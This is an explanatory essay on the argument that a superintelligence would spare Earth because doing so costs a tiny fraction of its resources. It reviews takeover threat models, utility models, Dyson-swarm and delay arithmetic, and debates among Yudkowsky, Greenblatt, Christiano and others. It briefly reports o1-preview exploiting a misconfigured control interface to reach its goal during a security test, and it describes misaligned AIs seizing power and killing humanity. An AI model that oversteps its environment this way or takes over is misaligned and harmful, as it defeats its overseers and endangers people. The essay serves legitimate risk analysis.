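# The "It Would Cost Only a Tiny Fraction" Argument in Debates about AI Risk

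## What the argument says and where it is used

The tiny-fraction argument is that an agent will make a concession because doing so would take only a very small share of its resources. People use this argument in many debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The agent may be a future AI, a civilization or a present-day company. The concession may be, for example, leaving Earth habitable or paying for a safety test.

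The best-known version concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), a loose online movement in favour of building AI as fast as possible, commonly claim that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will leave Earth alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied to a Twitter post that made this claim. He considers a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. The swarm would shade Earth unless the AI left a gap, which would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. He argues that the small size of the gap gives the AI no reason to leave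 it, since the AI would still end up with slightly less for everything else it wants to do.

### The missing premise

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The agent has resources R.
2. The concession costs c.
3. The share c/R is tiny.
4. Therefore the agent makes the concession.

The first three lines describe the AI's resources and how much of them an act would take. The fourth predicts what the AI will choose, but none of the first three mentions what it wants. If the second line were about painting the Moon green, which would also take a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, the same reasoning would imply that the AI will do it. It would also imply that the AI will paint the Moon red. The If Anyone Builds It website's *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more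 everyday example: keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would take almost no resources, yet almost nobody does it.

The fourth step follows from the third only with the added premise that the agent values the concession more than anything else c could buy. In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best other use of the resources it takes up. A family that lends its spare room to a cousin pays nothing, but it gives up the rent a lodger would have paid. If v is the value the agent places on the concession, and o is the opportunity cost of c, the agent has sufficient reason to concede when v is greater than o.

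That condition does not include R. Suppose each unit of energy lets an AI make one more of the thing it wants, and sparing Earth takes one unit. The AI should spare Earth if it values Earth's survival above one more of that thing, whether it owns ten units or ten trillion. Wealth matters only if it changes v or o. A tenth loaf of bread is worth less to a household than the first, and if an AI's wants work like that, then the richer it grows, the less it gives up by sparing Earth. But that is a claim about the AI's wants, and it needs an argument. The If Anyone Builds It website states that the AI would have to care about keeping eight billion humans alive "more than every other thing it could achieve with 800 gigawatts", the power their bodies run on.

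Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about humans could provide for them even in a much smaller solar system. A human body uses about 100 watts, and a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth would supply that much for everyone. He is right that humanity's survival depends mostly on whether the AI cares. But the size of the sacrifice also matters, because the less an AI has to give up to spare humanity, the less it has to care. The argument's careful defenders build on this point.

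The reply assumes that the AI has a further use for the sunlight, since otherwise it would lose nothing by leaving Earth alone. Yudkowsky grants that his story assumes at least one superintelligence that goes on to take all the sunlight. One reason he gives is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call that a failure and build another. He also cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's evaluators set its model o1-preview to break into a server and retrieve a piece of text. A fault kept the server from starting, so the model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command to print the text.

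Yudkowsky reads this as a sign that training on hard problems produces tenacity. It is decent evidence of tenacity at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence about how much sunlight a more capable system would want. Ryan Greenblatt gives a simpler argument for the same premise in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If several AIs hold some power, only a few of them need to want rapid industrial growth, unless the AIs coordinate or the others actively fight the expansion.

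### Three uses

People most often hope for the concession from a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers who reward an AI for answers that look right may create such a gap, much as a child praised for a tidy room may learn to shove everything under the bed. The request would come after a takeover, which Greenblatt defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes cases where they acquire it by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. After a takeover, people could not compel the AI to do anything, and their survival would depend on the resources it chose to devote to them. They might ask for an intact Earth, shelters for human bodies on a ruined one, or only digital copies of human minds. Greenblatt ranks these in that order, with an intact Earth requiring the most resources.

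Accelerationists make this argument in its bare form, but Greenblatt does not. He writes that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. His hope depends on the AI caring a little about humans, or on somebody else giving it something in return for behaving as if it did. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay predicting that humanity survives on a small allowance of resources, also makes survival conditional on "at least a slight endorsement by AIs of humanity's welfare".

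Writers on this subject often take R to be the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach. The endowment shrinks with time because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of range. Sparing humanity mainly delays an expanding AI, and Greenblatt guesses that this delay would reduce what the AIs could eventually have by less than a billionth.

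How much a delay matters to the agent depends on its discount rate, the rate at which it values a good less for each year it has to wait. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $110 in a year has a discount rate above 10 percent. A month's delay loses the same galaxies whether an AI is patient or not, but a patient AI would barely notice the month in a project lasting billions of years, while a very impatient one might consider it a serious loss.

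The strangest of the three uses involves trade between superintelligences. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) asks a future human civilization that has built a superintelligence on its own side and spread through much of the universe to spend a small fraction of its resources simulating societies about to build advanced AI. If the AI in one of these simulations takes over and binds itself never to harm the humans there, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. Shortly after taking over, an AI in the real world cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation, so it has a reason to give up one planet, Earth, for a chance at ten.

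The two sides of such a bargain cannot communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Philosophers and AI researchers call this acausal trade. Hikers do something fairly similar when they leave firewood in an unstaffed mountain hut, expecting that strangers like themselves have done the same in the next one. The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Greenblatt also allows for ordinary trade, in which aliens whom the AI meets later give it something in return for having kept humans alive.

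In Matolcsi's bargain, the AI gives up one planet and the distant civilization gives up a few more, so each side gives up only a tiny fraction of what it has. Each side also needs a reason to trade, which is the missing premise. The AI needs some use for the extra planets, and the civilization needs to want the rescue more than whatever else it could do with them. Matolcsi admits that a strict utilitarian, who counts only total welfare, would turn the deal down. He is relying on people who do not want their friends and their friends' children to die, and he offers to be one of the people who give up planets.

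When the argument is applied to AI companies, the agents already exist and the sums are in dollars. The concession is the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. Claudia Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argues that safety testing costs too little compared with training a model to slow innovation. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), similarly calls the effect of safety measures on the technological race between the US and China "too small to matter". A reply on another blog, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, summarises his estimate as at most 1 to 2 percent of training costs.

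Wilson and Alexander are both answering people who say that America cannot afford safety rules. Showing that the rules would cost little is the right response to that objection. If a legislature then makes testing compulsory, companies have a reason to pay for it because they would be penalized for skipping it. But the same figures are not grounds for expecting companies to pay for testing without being required to.

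### Affordable, motivated, done

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that the agent could make the concession with little loss, that it has some reason to make it, and that it will make it.

Physics and arithmetic can settle what share of the Sun's light an AI would give up by sparing Earth. The two camps barely disagree about that share, and Yudkowsky's own figure is roughly the one his opponents would want to cite. Whether the AI has a reason to give up that light depends on its values and on the incentives that others create for it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for one, thinks an AI might well care slightly about the people who made it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay correctly objected that refuting the crude argument leaves Christiano's untouched, and therefore cannot establish that a superintelligence would kill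 everyone. Yudkowsky says much the same about the scope of his essay, which attacks only the inference that Earth would be safe because the solar system is large. He objects to readers who, once that inference fails, switch to saying that the AI will love humanity like a parent, and who would have switched to the size of the solar system if he had addressed love first.

An AI could have a real reason to keep people alive and still not act on it. Many people wish ants no harm, and some are even fond of them, but hardly anyone brings them sugar. Another commenter on the essay imagines an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival. While machines are dismantling Earth, though, air, food and a protected place to live would have to be manufactured, which would cost more than a dollar. The same commenter points out that an AI might prefer a world with one more happy human in it, all else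 being equal, but never act on that preference because all else is never equal.

Greenblatt takes this problem seriously for a more mundane reason. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities that need few resources but have nothing to do with their main business, because even a trivial errand takes attention and planning. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have a slight wish to keep humans alive and never get around to it. He suggests that an AI running an enormous industrial project might handle such errands better than people do.

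AI companies' conduct is partly on record, which allows a rough check on how much affordability leads them to invest in safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the companies and concluded that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. Olson criticizes this low spending on safety staff, whereas Wilson treats the low price of safety testing as a reason not to fear a testing requirement.

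In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Existential safety, which includes keeping a very capable system under human control, was the weakest category across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk. It bases its grades largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, and supplements these with a survey. The three failing companies were among the four that did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose.

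## How small the cost of sparing humanity would be

Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and 150 million kilometres from the Sun. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so Earth's share of it is the area of the planet's disc divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres. That comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion, the figure in Yudkowsky's argument.

Human bodies need far less. Eight billion of them run on 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Keeping people alive would take more than that, because bodies run on food, and crops turn only around 1 percent of the light they receive into food. People also heat homes and run machines. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2021), puts humanity's total energy use at about 12 trillion watts. Supplying that, plus the light to grow everyone's food, would take roughly 90 trillion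 watts, which is still only a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

These are shares of a single star, but an AI planning to spread through the universe would be considering many more. Ord estimates that a civilization starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. On his figures, the sunlight reaching Earth is about five millionths of a trillionth of a trillionth of those stars' total light. If the AI lost only light by sparing Earth, it would lose almost nothing.

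### Why delay costs more than sunlight

The larger cost is time. An AI that had just taken over would start with factories on Earth, and the fastest way to expand would be to build more of them there. But factories give off heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. If industry on Earth released heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs, about a hundred times humanity's present energy use, the planet would warm by roughly 0.7°C. An AI in a hurry would release far more heat than that, and the If Anyone Builds It website suggests that it might boil off the oceans to cool its computers. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to grow more slowly until it had moved its industry into space. This would delay every later step, including the arrival of its probes at the farthest galaxies.

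In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argues that rapid industrialization wrecking the climate is a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm, and a more plausible one. Soares had suggested that the AI would also burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that holds for the whole planet, the biosphere contains as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. Burning it could still speed up the early stage, when the AI cannot yet collect much of the Sun's light, but Christiano considers this negligible compared with the slowdown from keeping Earth livable.

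Starting later puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. A signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach a galaxy that is now just under 16.5 billion light years away, but one sent next year would never get there. The galaxy would still be visible, since light it gave off long ago is still arriving. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already too far away to reach.

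Ord calculates that the radius of the reachable region, about 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. He rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, which is about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore loses about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the cosmic endowment, or one part in 60 billion. The share is about the same for spacecraft travelling at 2 percent of the speed of light or faster.

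Delay also wastes resources that stay within reach, because stars keep burning while nobody uses their light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he also concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This implies that a year's delay wastes less than a billionth of the total, and a month's delay less than a ten-billionth. With the galaxies that slip out of reach included, the total loss from a month's delay is about one part in ten billion at most.

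The length of the delay is much less certain. Christiano guesses "more like a month than a year", and thinks killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Greenblatt's guess of less than a billionth is based on a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Neither derives the delay from a model of how fast the AI's industry would grow. But their guesses don't have to be very accurate for the conclusion to hold. At Ord's rate, it takes five years to lose a billionth of the galaxies. If the true delay were a hundred times Christiano's month, or about eight years, the AI would lose about two billionths of them.

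Christiano adds that on the views of Yudkowsky and Soares, which he finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. They expect AI to advance extremely fast, and an AI that could move its industry off the planet within weeks would lose little by waiting. So in the scenario that worries them most, the AI would give up very little by sparing Earth. An impatient AI, or one racing against rivals, would give up more.

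Ord also warns that the standard model of an accelerating universe is not settled, and that his limits may not hold if the expansion stops accelerating. A delay might then put fewer galaxies out of reach, so sparing Earth would mean giving up even less.

Sparing humanity would also mean guarding people, in addition to the delay. Soares points out that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards per person would not use much energy compared with the human bodies themselves. Even if the guards used ten times as much power as the people, together they would need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output.

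### Earth inside a Dyson swarm

Once the AI's industry had moved into space, Earth would still need sunlight. Each solar collector in a Dyson swarm would follow its own orbit, because a solid shell around a star would be too weak to hold together. Collectors nearer to the Sun than Earth have to orbit faster than Earth, as explained on the If Anyone Builds It website, so a gap left in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would soon drift out of line with the planet. To keep Earth lit, each collector would have to turn edge-on or steer aside whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun.

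The gap would also have to let out more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, because the Sun is much wider than Earth and light from its whole disc has to get through. In a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the opening would be about 850,000 kilometres across. It would let out about one part in 75,000 of the Sun's light. Nearly all of that would miss Earth, although collectors farther out could catch most of it. A cruder design would avoid the steering by leaving a permanent empty ring in the plane of Earth's orbit, at a loss of about 0.7 percent of the Sun's light.

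Even the ring would hardly slow an expanding AI. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculated that launching probes to colonize the entire reachable universe would take about six hours of the Sun's energy. Collecting that energy would take ten microseconds longer without the light that falls on Earth, about a third of a second longer with the wide gap, and about two and a half minutes longer with the empty ring.

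Waste heat is a more serious problem. Collectors heat up as they use the Sun's energy and radiate that heat as infrared. If a nearly complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power from this infrared as it now gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. Doubling the power that Earth absorbs would warm it by around 50°C. The AI would have to aim the infrared away from Earth, which is probably possible but would take deliberate effort.

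An AI could instead build the swarm farther out. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) found that life on Earth could continue only if a sphere of solar panels extended beyond Earth's orbit. His example, a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. An AI limited to this design would need about six days to collect its launch energy, and at Ord's rate the extra days would put about three trillionths of the galaxies out of reach.

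Construction could cost more than that. The design uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. A panel that far out receives about a thirtieth of the light it would get at Mercury's distance, so it would take much longer to collect as much energy as was used to make it. If building the sphere there took five years longer, the cost of sparing Earth would rise to about a billionth.

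A swarm would also need upkeep to prevent collisions. *Dust to Dust* (2026) explains that a swarm needs collectors on orbits at every tilt to catch light leaving the Sun in every direction, and that collectors will run into each other unless the builders space those orbits very carefully. In *Ground to Dust*, the astronomer Brian Lacki (2025) calculated how long a swarm would last without guidance. In a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, with random orbits, the average collector could expect its first collision within about two months. But fragments from the earliest collisions would smash other collectors, and this chain reaction could destroy the whole swarm much sooner, in about two days. Careful spacing delays the problem, but the planets' gravity can make the orbits cross again within some millions of years.

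Keeping a gap in the swarm so that sunlight reaches Earth would take few extra resources, since an AI would have to steer its collectors anyway to protect the swarm. The greater concern is that people on Earth would have daylight only while the AI kept the gap open, so its goodwill might have to last for billions of years.

Sparing humanity would require an AI to give up much more if it wanted the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* argues that advanced computers need mass and energy as raw material, and that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. It predicts that an advanced AI will convert at least half the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. To spare Earth, the AI would have to leave the Sun intact or light the planet some other way. Leaving the Sun intact would mean giving up nearly everything available to an AI that planned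 to stay within the solar system. But if the AI expected to reach 10²¹ stars or more, the Sun would be at most a billionth of a trillionth of the total, far less than it would lose through a month's delay.

### Cheaper ways to keep people alive

An AI could avoid most of these losses by saving people without saving Earth. Greenblatt warns that an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. If it cared only about human survival, it would have no reason to preserve forests and oceans.

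People in shelters would keep their bodies, their memories and one another, but they would lose the outdoors and most other living things, and they would depend on the AI's machines for air. They would need a trivial amount of energy, but the AI would have to build homes for eight billion people and move them in before its industry made the surface unlivable. That would take time too, though Greenblatt expects it to set the AI back less than preserving the planet would.

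Scanned minds would need even less. Armstrong and Sandberg take 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate of the data in a human brain, and calculate that a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10²² bits per gram. At that density, eight billion minds would fit into about 130 grams of diamond. Stored minds would think and feel only if they were run, which takes computing power. Bostrom puts the processing power of a brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less, and that of a computer powered by a whole star at 10⁴². Running all eight billion minds at normal speed would therefore use less than one part in a thousand trillion of the computing power the Sun could support.

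Greenblatt guesses that keeping people only as scanned minds might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or even less. At Ord's rate, a trillionth corresponds to just under two days of delay. To stay within that limit, the AI would have to scan eight billion brains while barely slowing anything else down.

Philosophers have long disputed whether such a scan would be the same person or a copy that starts up after the original has died. Greenblatt counts scanning as survival if the person would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise. He also counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without informed consent so that they become an extremely different person. Soares likewise does not count humanity as surviving if the AI replaces it with an improved imitation. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it, for instance to stop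 wild animals from suffering.

A satirical comment on Yudkowsky's essay illustrates how little an AI might keep. A future AI refuses a plea to spare Earth because simulated humans would suit its research better. It plans to run them on a tiny fraction of the Sun's power and reset them to 1999, before they had encountered advanced AI.

Even on an intact Earth, people would have lost control of the future. Another commenter on the essay thinks they would be pets at best, perhaps with great freedom in their personal lives but no influence on where civilization went. Shulman argues that a small allowance need not confine people to the solar system or to primitive technology, since an AI would give up little by avoiding both. He also argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares accepts that many people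 would say so if asked, but suspects they would change their minds on reflection.

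## When an agent pays a small cost

If sparing Earth delayed an AI's expansion by a month, the AI would lose at most about one ten-billionth of the cosmic endowment. Whether it would accept that loss depends heavily on how much it values having slightly more or less, as a simple model illustrates.

Suppose an agent has resources R. It spends an amount x on a concession and the rest, R − x, on its main goal. It gives the concession a weight of w and the main goal 1 − w, and chooses x to maximize the weighted total. Let w be one billionth, so that the agent cares about the concession, but only barely.

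### Linear preferences

Under a linear preference, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. If the agent has linear preferences about both the concession and its main goal, it is maximizing

(1 − w)(R − x) + wx.

If the agent moves one unit to the concession, it gains a billionth of a point and loses almost a whole point. The same holds for every later unit, so the agent spends nothing on the concession, however rich it is. It would still spend nothing if w were 49 percent, but it would spend everything if w were 51 percent.

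A commenter on Greenblatt's notes about AI takeover gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. If the two fruits cost the same, she buys only peaches rather than filling 1 percent of her basket with apples.

### Diminishing returns

Most people would get tired of peaches. Economists often represent such diminishing returns with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Going from one planet to two is then worth as much as going from a billion planets to two billion. If the agent values both uses of its resources in this way, it is maximizing

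(1 − w) ln(R − x) + w ln x.

The agent does best when one more unit of resources would be worth the same in either use, so (1 − w)/(R − x) = w/x, which gives x = wR. An agent with a weight of one billionth therefore devotes one billionth of its resources to the concession. With that weight, an AI that expected to reach 10²¹ stars would set aside the equivalent of a trillion stars for humanity, and a month's delay would use up at most a tenth of that.

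Some of this generosity comes from the choice of formula. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the agent treats spending nothing on the concession as infinitely bad. A milder version replaces ln x with ln(1 + x), which makes spending nothing worth zero. The agent then spends about wR − 1 units, or nothing if that number is negative. With a weight of one billionth, an agent with 100 million units spends nothing, while an agent with a trillion units spends 999. With this formula, a richer agent is more generous, as accelerationists assume.

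For this to work, the main goal must have diminishing returns. If the main goal is linear and only the concession has diminishing returns, the agent devotes the same small amount to the concession however many resources it gains, because each extra unit put toward the main goal adds the same value.

In his essay on Earth's sunlight, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has republished, Yudkowsky says he suspects that training will give an AI a jumble of perhaps a hundred different wants. He thinks there will probably be at least one that the AI can always satisfy a little better by using one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, which would give it a use for all the Sun's light. But if the benefit of each further erg kept shrinking, even a slight concern for humans would eventually outweigh it. The benefit stays high only if at least one want is linear or close to it, meaning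 that each further erg adds about as much as the last. A very rich AI would then put almost every further unit of energy into that want.

Some goals can be met so fully that more resources don't help. HexHex is a program that plays the board game Hex, and its developers trained it only to maximize its chance of winning. They found that once it is sure to win, it doesn't take the quickest path, since winning faster doesn't raise that chance. If an AI's goals were all like this, then beyond a certain point it would lose nothing by using resources for something else, and even a very weak preference for sparing humanity would be enough for it to do so.

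### A wish with a fixed price

The survival of the people now alive is roughly all-or-nothing. An AI might have a satiable preference for it, meaning one that a limited amount of resources can fully meet. Suppose meeting this preference is worth v to the AI and takes c units of resources. The AI gains v if it spends at least c, and nothing if it spends less.

If the AI's main goal is linear in resources and the whole cosmic endowment is worth 1 to it, a month's delay loses it up to one ten-billionth. It would accept the delay if it valued humanity's survival at one billionth, which is at least ten times the loss, but refuse if it valued survival at one trillionth. In the second case it also wouldn't provide a hundredth of the help, because a hundredth of a habitable planet keeps nobody alive. It might still scan people's brains, if that sacrifices as little as Greenblatt guesses.

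When an agent gives up only a little, even a tiny preference is enough, as long as it outweighs the loss. This is the strongest version of the tiny-fraction argument, and Christiano makes it in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that an AI would give up so little by sparing humanity that even a very weak preference for doing so would matter more than the extra resources it could get by killing everyone. He acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a weak preference for humanity's death.

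### Slight caring and a slight share

The three cases explain an objection that the commenter with the peaches raised against Greenblatt. Suppose that if the AI spares Earth now, it loses one galaxy that it could have colonized later. That may be only a billionth of the galaxies within reach, but it contains a hundred billion stars. An AI that is slightly fond of humans has to weigh them against everything it could do with those stars. The commenter argues that Greenblatt has assumed, without saying so, strongly diminishing returns in all the AI's other wants. Without diminishing returns, the commenter expects an AI that cares slightly about humans to give up nothing for them.

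In another comment on the Redwood Research post, a reader imagines an AI that loses one point for every living human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, as much as it could gain from eight million stars. If only the Sun were at stake, this AI would leave humanity alone. The reader expects that it would also slow its industry for humanity's sake.

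On Ord's figures, though, the AI would hardly slow down at all, because eight million out of 10²¹ stars become unreachable in about 20 minutes. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each person at about two stars, 2,000 times as much as the reader supposed. With the reader's valuation and 10²³ reachable stars, it would wait about 13 seconds.

A larger universe therefore makes this AI less likely to make the concession. A delay loses it a fixed share of the stars it could reach, so it loses more stars in a larger universe, while its concern for humans stays the same. This would not apply to an AI whose main goal had logarithmic returns, because losing one ten-billionth of its resources would matter equally little to it in a universe of any size.

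Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources. He said he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. An AI might prefer a future with humans but be unwilling to give up a galaxy for them. He would call that a slight preference, and he agrees that it would not save anyone. He is predicting the kind of concern that leads an agent to set aside a small share of its resources, even after learning that it is extremely rich.

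Part of this reply is true by definition, since an agent that cares enough to give up a small share of its resources will do so. The remaining disagreement is about how likely an AI is to care in this way. The commenter thinks caring in proportion to one's wealth is a human habit and a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour.

Greenblatt also points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when sparing them would mean giving up so little. This is a good reason to doubt that every intelligent agent weighs each galaxy as the linear model does. But it isn't obviously an example of giving away a share. Someone who refuses to commit murder for a galaxy may simply have a rule against killing, rather than an amount they are willing to give up for other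 people's lives. That rule would hold for two galaxies as well. An AI with such a rule would spare humanity almost regardless of how much it had to give up, so it would hardly matter that the amount is small.

Christiano describes another way an agent could end up giving away a share. In exchanges with Soares and others, collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* (2024), he measures an agent's kindness by how much of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want. He adds that some agents resemble an economy of many smaller agents, and that one can then ask what fraction of those are kind.

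Suppose a company has a billion shares, and one belongs to a woman who gives all her income to a donkey sanctuary. If the company pays out its profits, the sanctuary gets a billionth of them, but if the shareholders vote on a single use for all the profits, the sanctuary gets nothing. The sanctuary can benefit even if no shareholder has diminishing returns, as long as the shareholders divide the money before spending it. An AI made up of competing drives might divide its resources among them in the same way, or its strongest drive might determine how it uses all of them.

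### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky compares an agent with no interest in the concession to Bernard Arnault. Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, but Yudkowsky argues that a stranger shouldn't expect $77 from him.

Many readers took this as a claim about Arnault's character, or about rich people in general. Yudkowsky therefore clarified that a powerful mind, by default, won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He was not denying that Arnault had ever done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and Yudkowsky, who is much less rich, could spend $77 on a Lego set. Whether either man makes the purchase depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and little on how rich he is.

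He also considers what would happen if Arnault spent $77 each on random things until his money ran out. He could pay for about 2.2 billion of them, but there are many more things than that someone could do with $77. If there were a trillion, each would have about a 0.2 percent chance of getting the money. Someone who reasons only from the low price would have to predict that Arnault pays for all of them, which he could not afford to do.

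Commenters on the essay replied that Arnault is a bad example because he does give money away. One said he had given around $100 million to charity, which is more than a million times $77. Anyone who predicted from his wealth that he would give something to the less fortunate would have been right.

The example would have been clearer if Yudkowsky had addressed charitable giving. According to one commenter, an earlier version on Twitter did. It used Bill Gates and acknowledged that he gives to charity, but said that he does so for his own purposes, so a particular stranger still shouldn't expect a cheque. A commenter also mentioned Arnault's support for the rebuilding of Notre-Dame and for French food kitchens. A large fortune may be decent evidence that its owner will give something to somebody, but it is much weaker evidence about who will receive it, and in the case of AI, humanity needs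 to be the recipient.

Another reply is that humanity would be asking to keep what it already had, not asking for a gift. In one commenter's version of the comparison, you founded a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault took it over against your will and expanded it until it earned $170 billion a year. You now ask him to keep paying you the $77 as a pension so that you don't starve. The commenter thinks the real Arnault would agree, and he probably would.

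Unlike the stranger, the person claiming the pension has a special connection to the fortune that few others share. The claim also appeals to a sense of fairness that nearly all humans have to some degree. An AI without that sense would have no more reason to pay the pension than to pay the stranger. The commenter partly conceded this by saying that the example might not carry over to superintelligences. So the pension is a good argument for an agent that already cares about what it owes to those it has displaced.

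### One Earth and many claimants

A third reply is that too many people could ask Arnault for $77. Giving it to everyone on Earth would take about $617 billion, more than three times what he has. He has to refuse nearly all such requests, so it is no surprise that he refuses yours. An AI doesn't face eight billion such requests, because there is only one Earth to ask for. The commenter who made this point thought Arnault would probably spend $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

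The satirical AI that preferred simulated humans answers that if it gave humans an Earth, the previous generation of AIs would want one too, and so would the generation before that. It thinks more highly of the hominids who invented fire and language, and might have considered saving an Earth for them. It also asks why humans didn't set Africa aside for the remaining wild primates, or do more for the millions of species they have driven extinct.

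Whether this matters depends on how much the AI is willing to give up. Suppose that satisfying each claimant takes roughly a ten-billionth of its resources. A hundred generations of AIs would together take one part in a hundred million, and ten million species would take 0.1 percent. An AI willing to give up 0.1 percent could satisfy all those species. But if it had set aside only a billionth of its resources for all such claims, it could satisfy ten claimants, and humanity would benefit only if it were one of them.

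Humans may have a better claim to a share of the sunlight than most species. One commenter noted that humans started the process that led to AI, which no other living species did. Unlike Neanderthals, they are also still alive, so an AI would have to decide what happens to them.

Humans benefit from already being alive only if the AI thinks that matters. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, suspects that after enough reflection he would give no special consideration to creatures that happened to be alive in 2022. He might prefer possible creatures that seemed more worth caring about. The number of possible creatures has no obvious limit, so an AI that reasoned this way could be very kind by its own standards and still not spare Earth. Christiano answers that such impartiality between existing and possible creatures is typical of utilitarians and very rare among everyone else.

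### Better uses close by

Soares thinks an agent may refuse a cheap concession to beings it likes if it could get something it prefers for the same price. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship.

Soares generalizes this to small shares of any size, arguing that an agent can easily avoid spending even a trillionth of its resources on something if there is "something even better" nearby to spend them on. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilization would probably teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. He anticipates the objection that they might copy the civilization and do both if this took few enough resources, but he doubts that they would.

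In the model, the opportunity cost of a concession includes other ways of satisfying the same wish. An AI that would give a billionth of its resources to "humans" might be able to get more of what it likes about humans from redesigned ones. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares this to wanting a pet and getting a plush toy instead. The AI might also have other small wishes for how to use Earth. The commenter who wrote about peaches suggests that it might be slightly inclined to make the planet beautiful, or to turn it into a source of rewarding work for a digital assistant. If small motives are strong enough to save humanity, these may be strong enough to interfere. Greenblatt responds that keeping people alive would take few resources even if the AI also did something that destroyed Earth.

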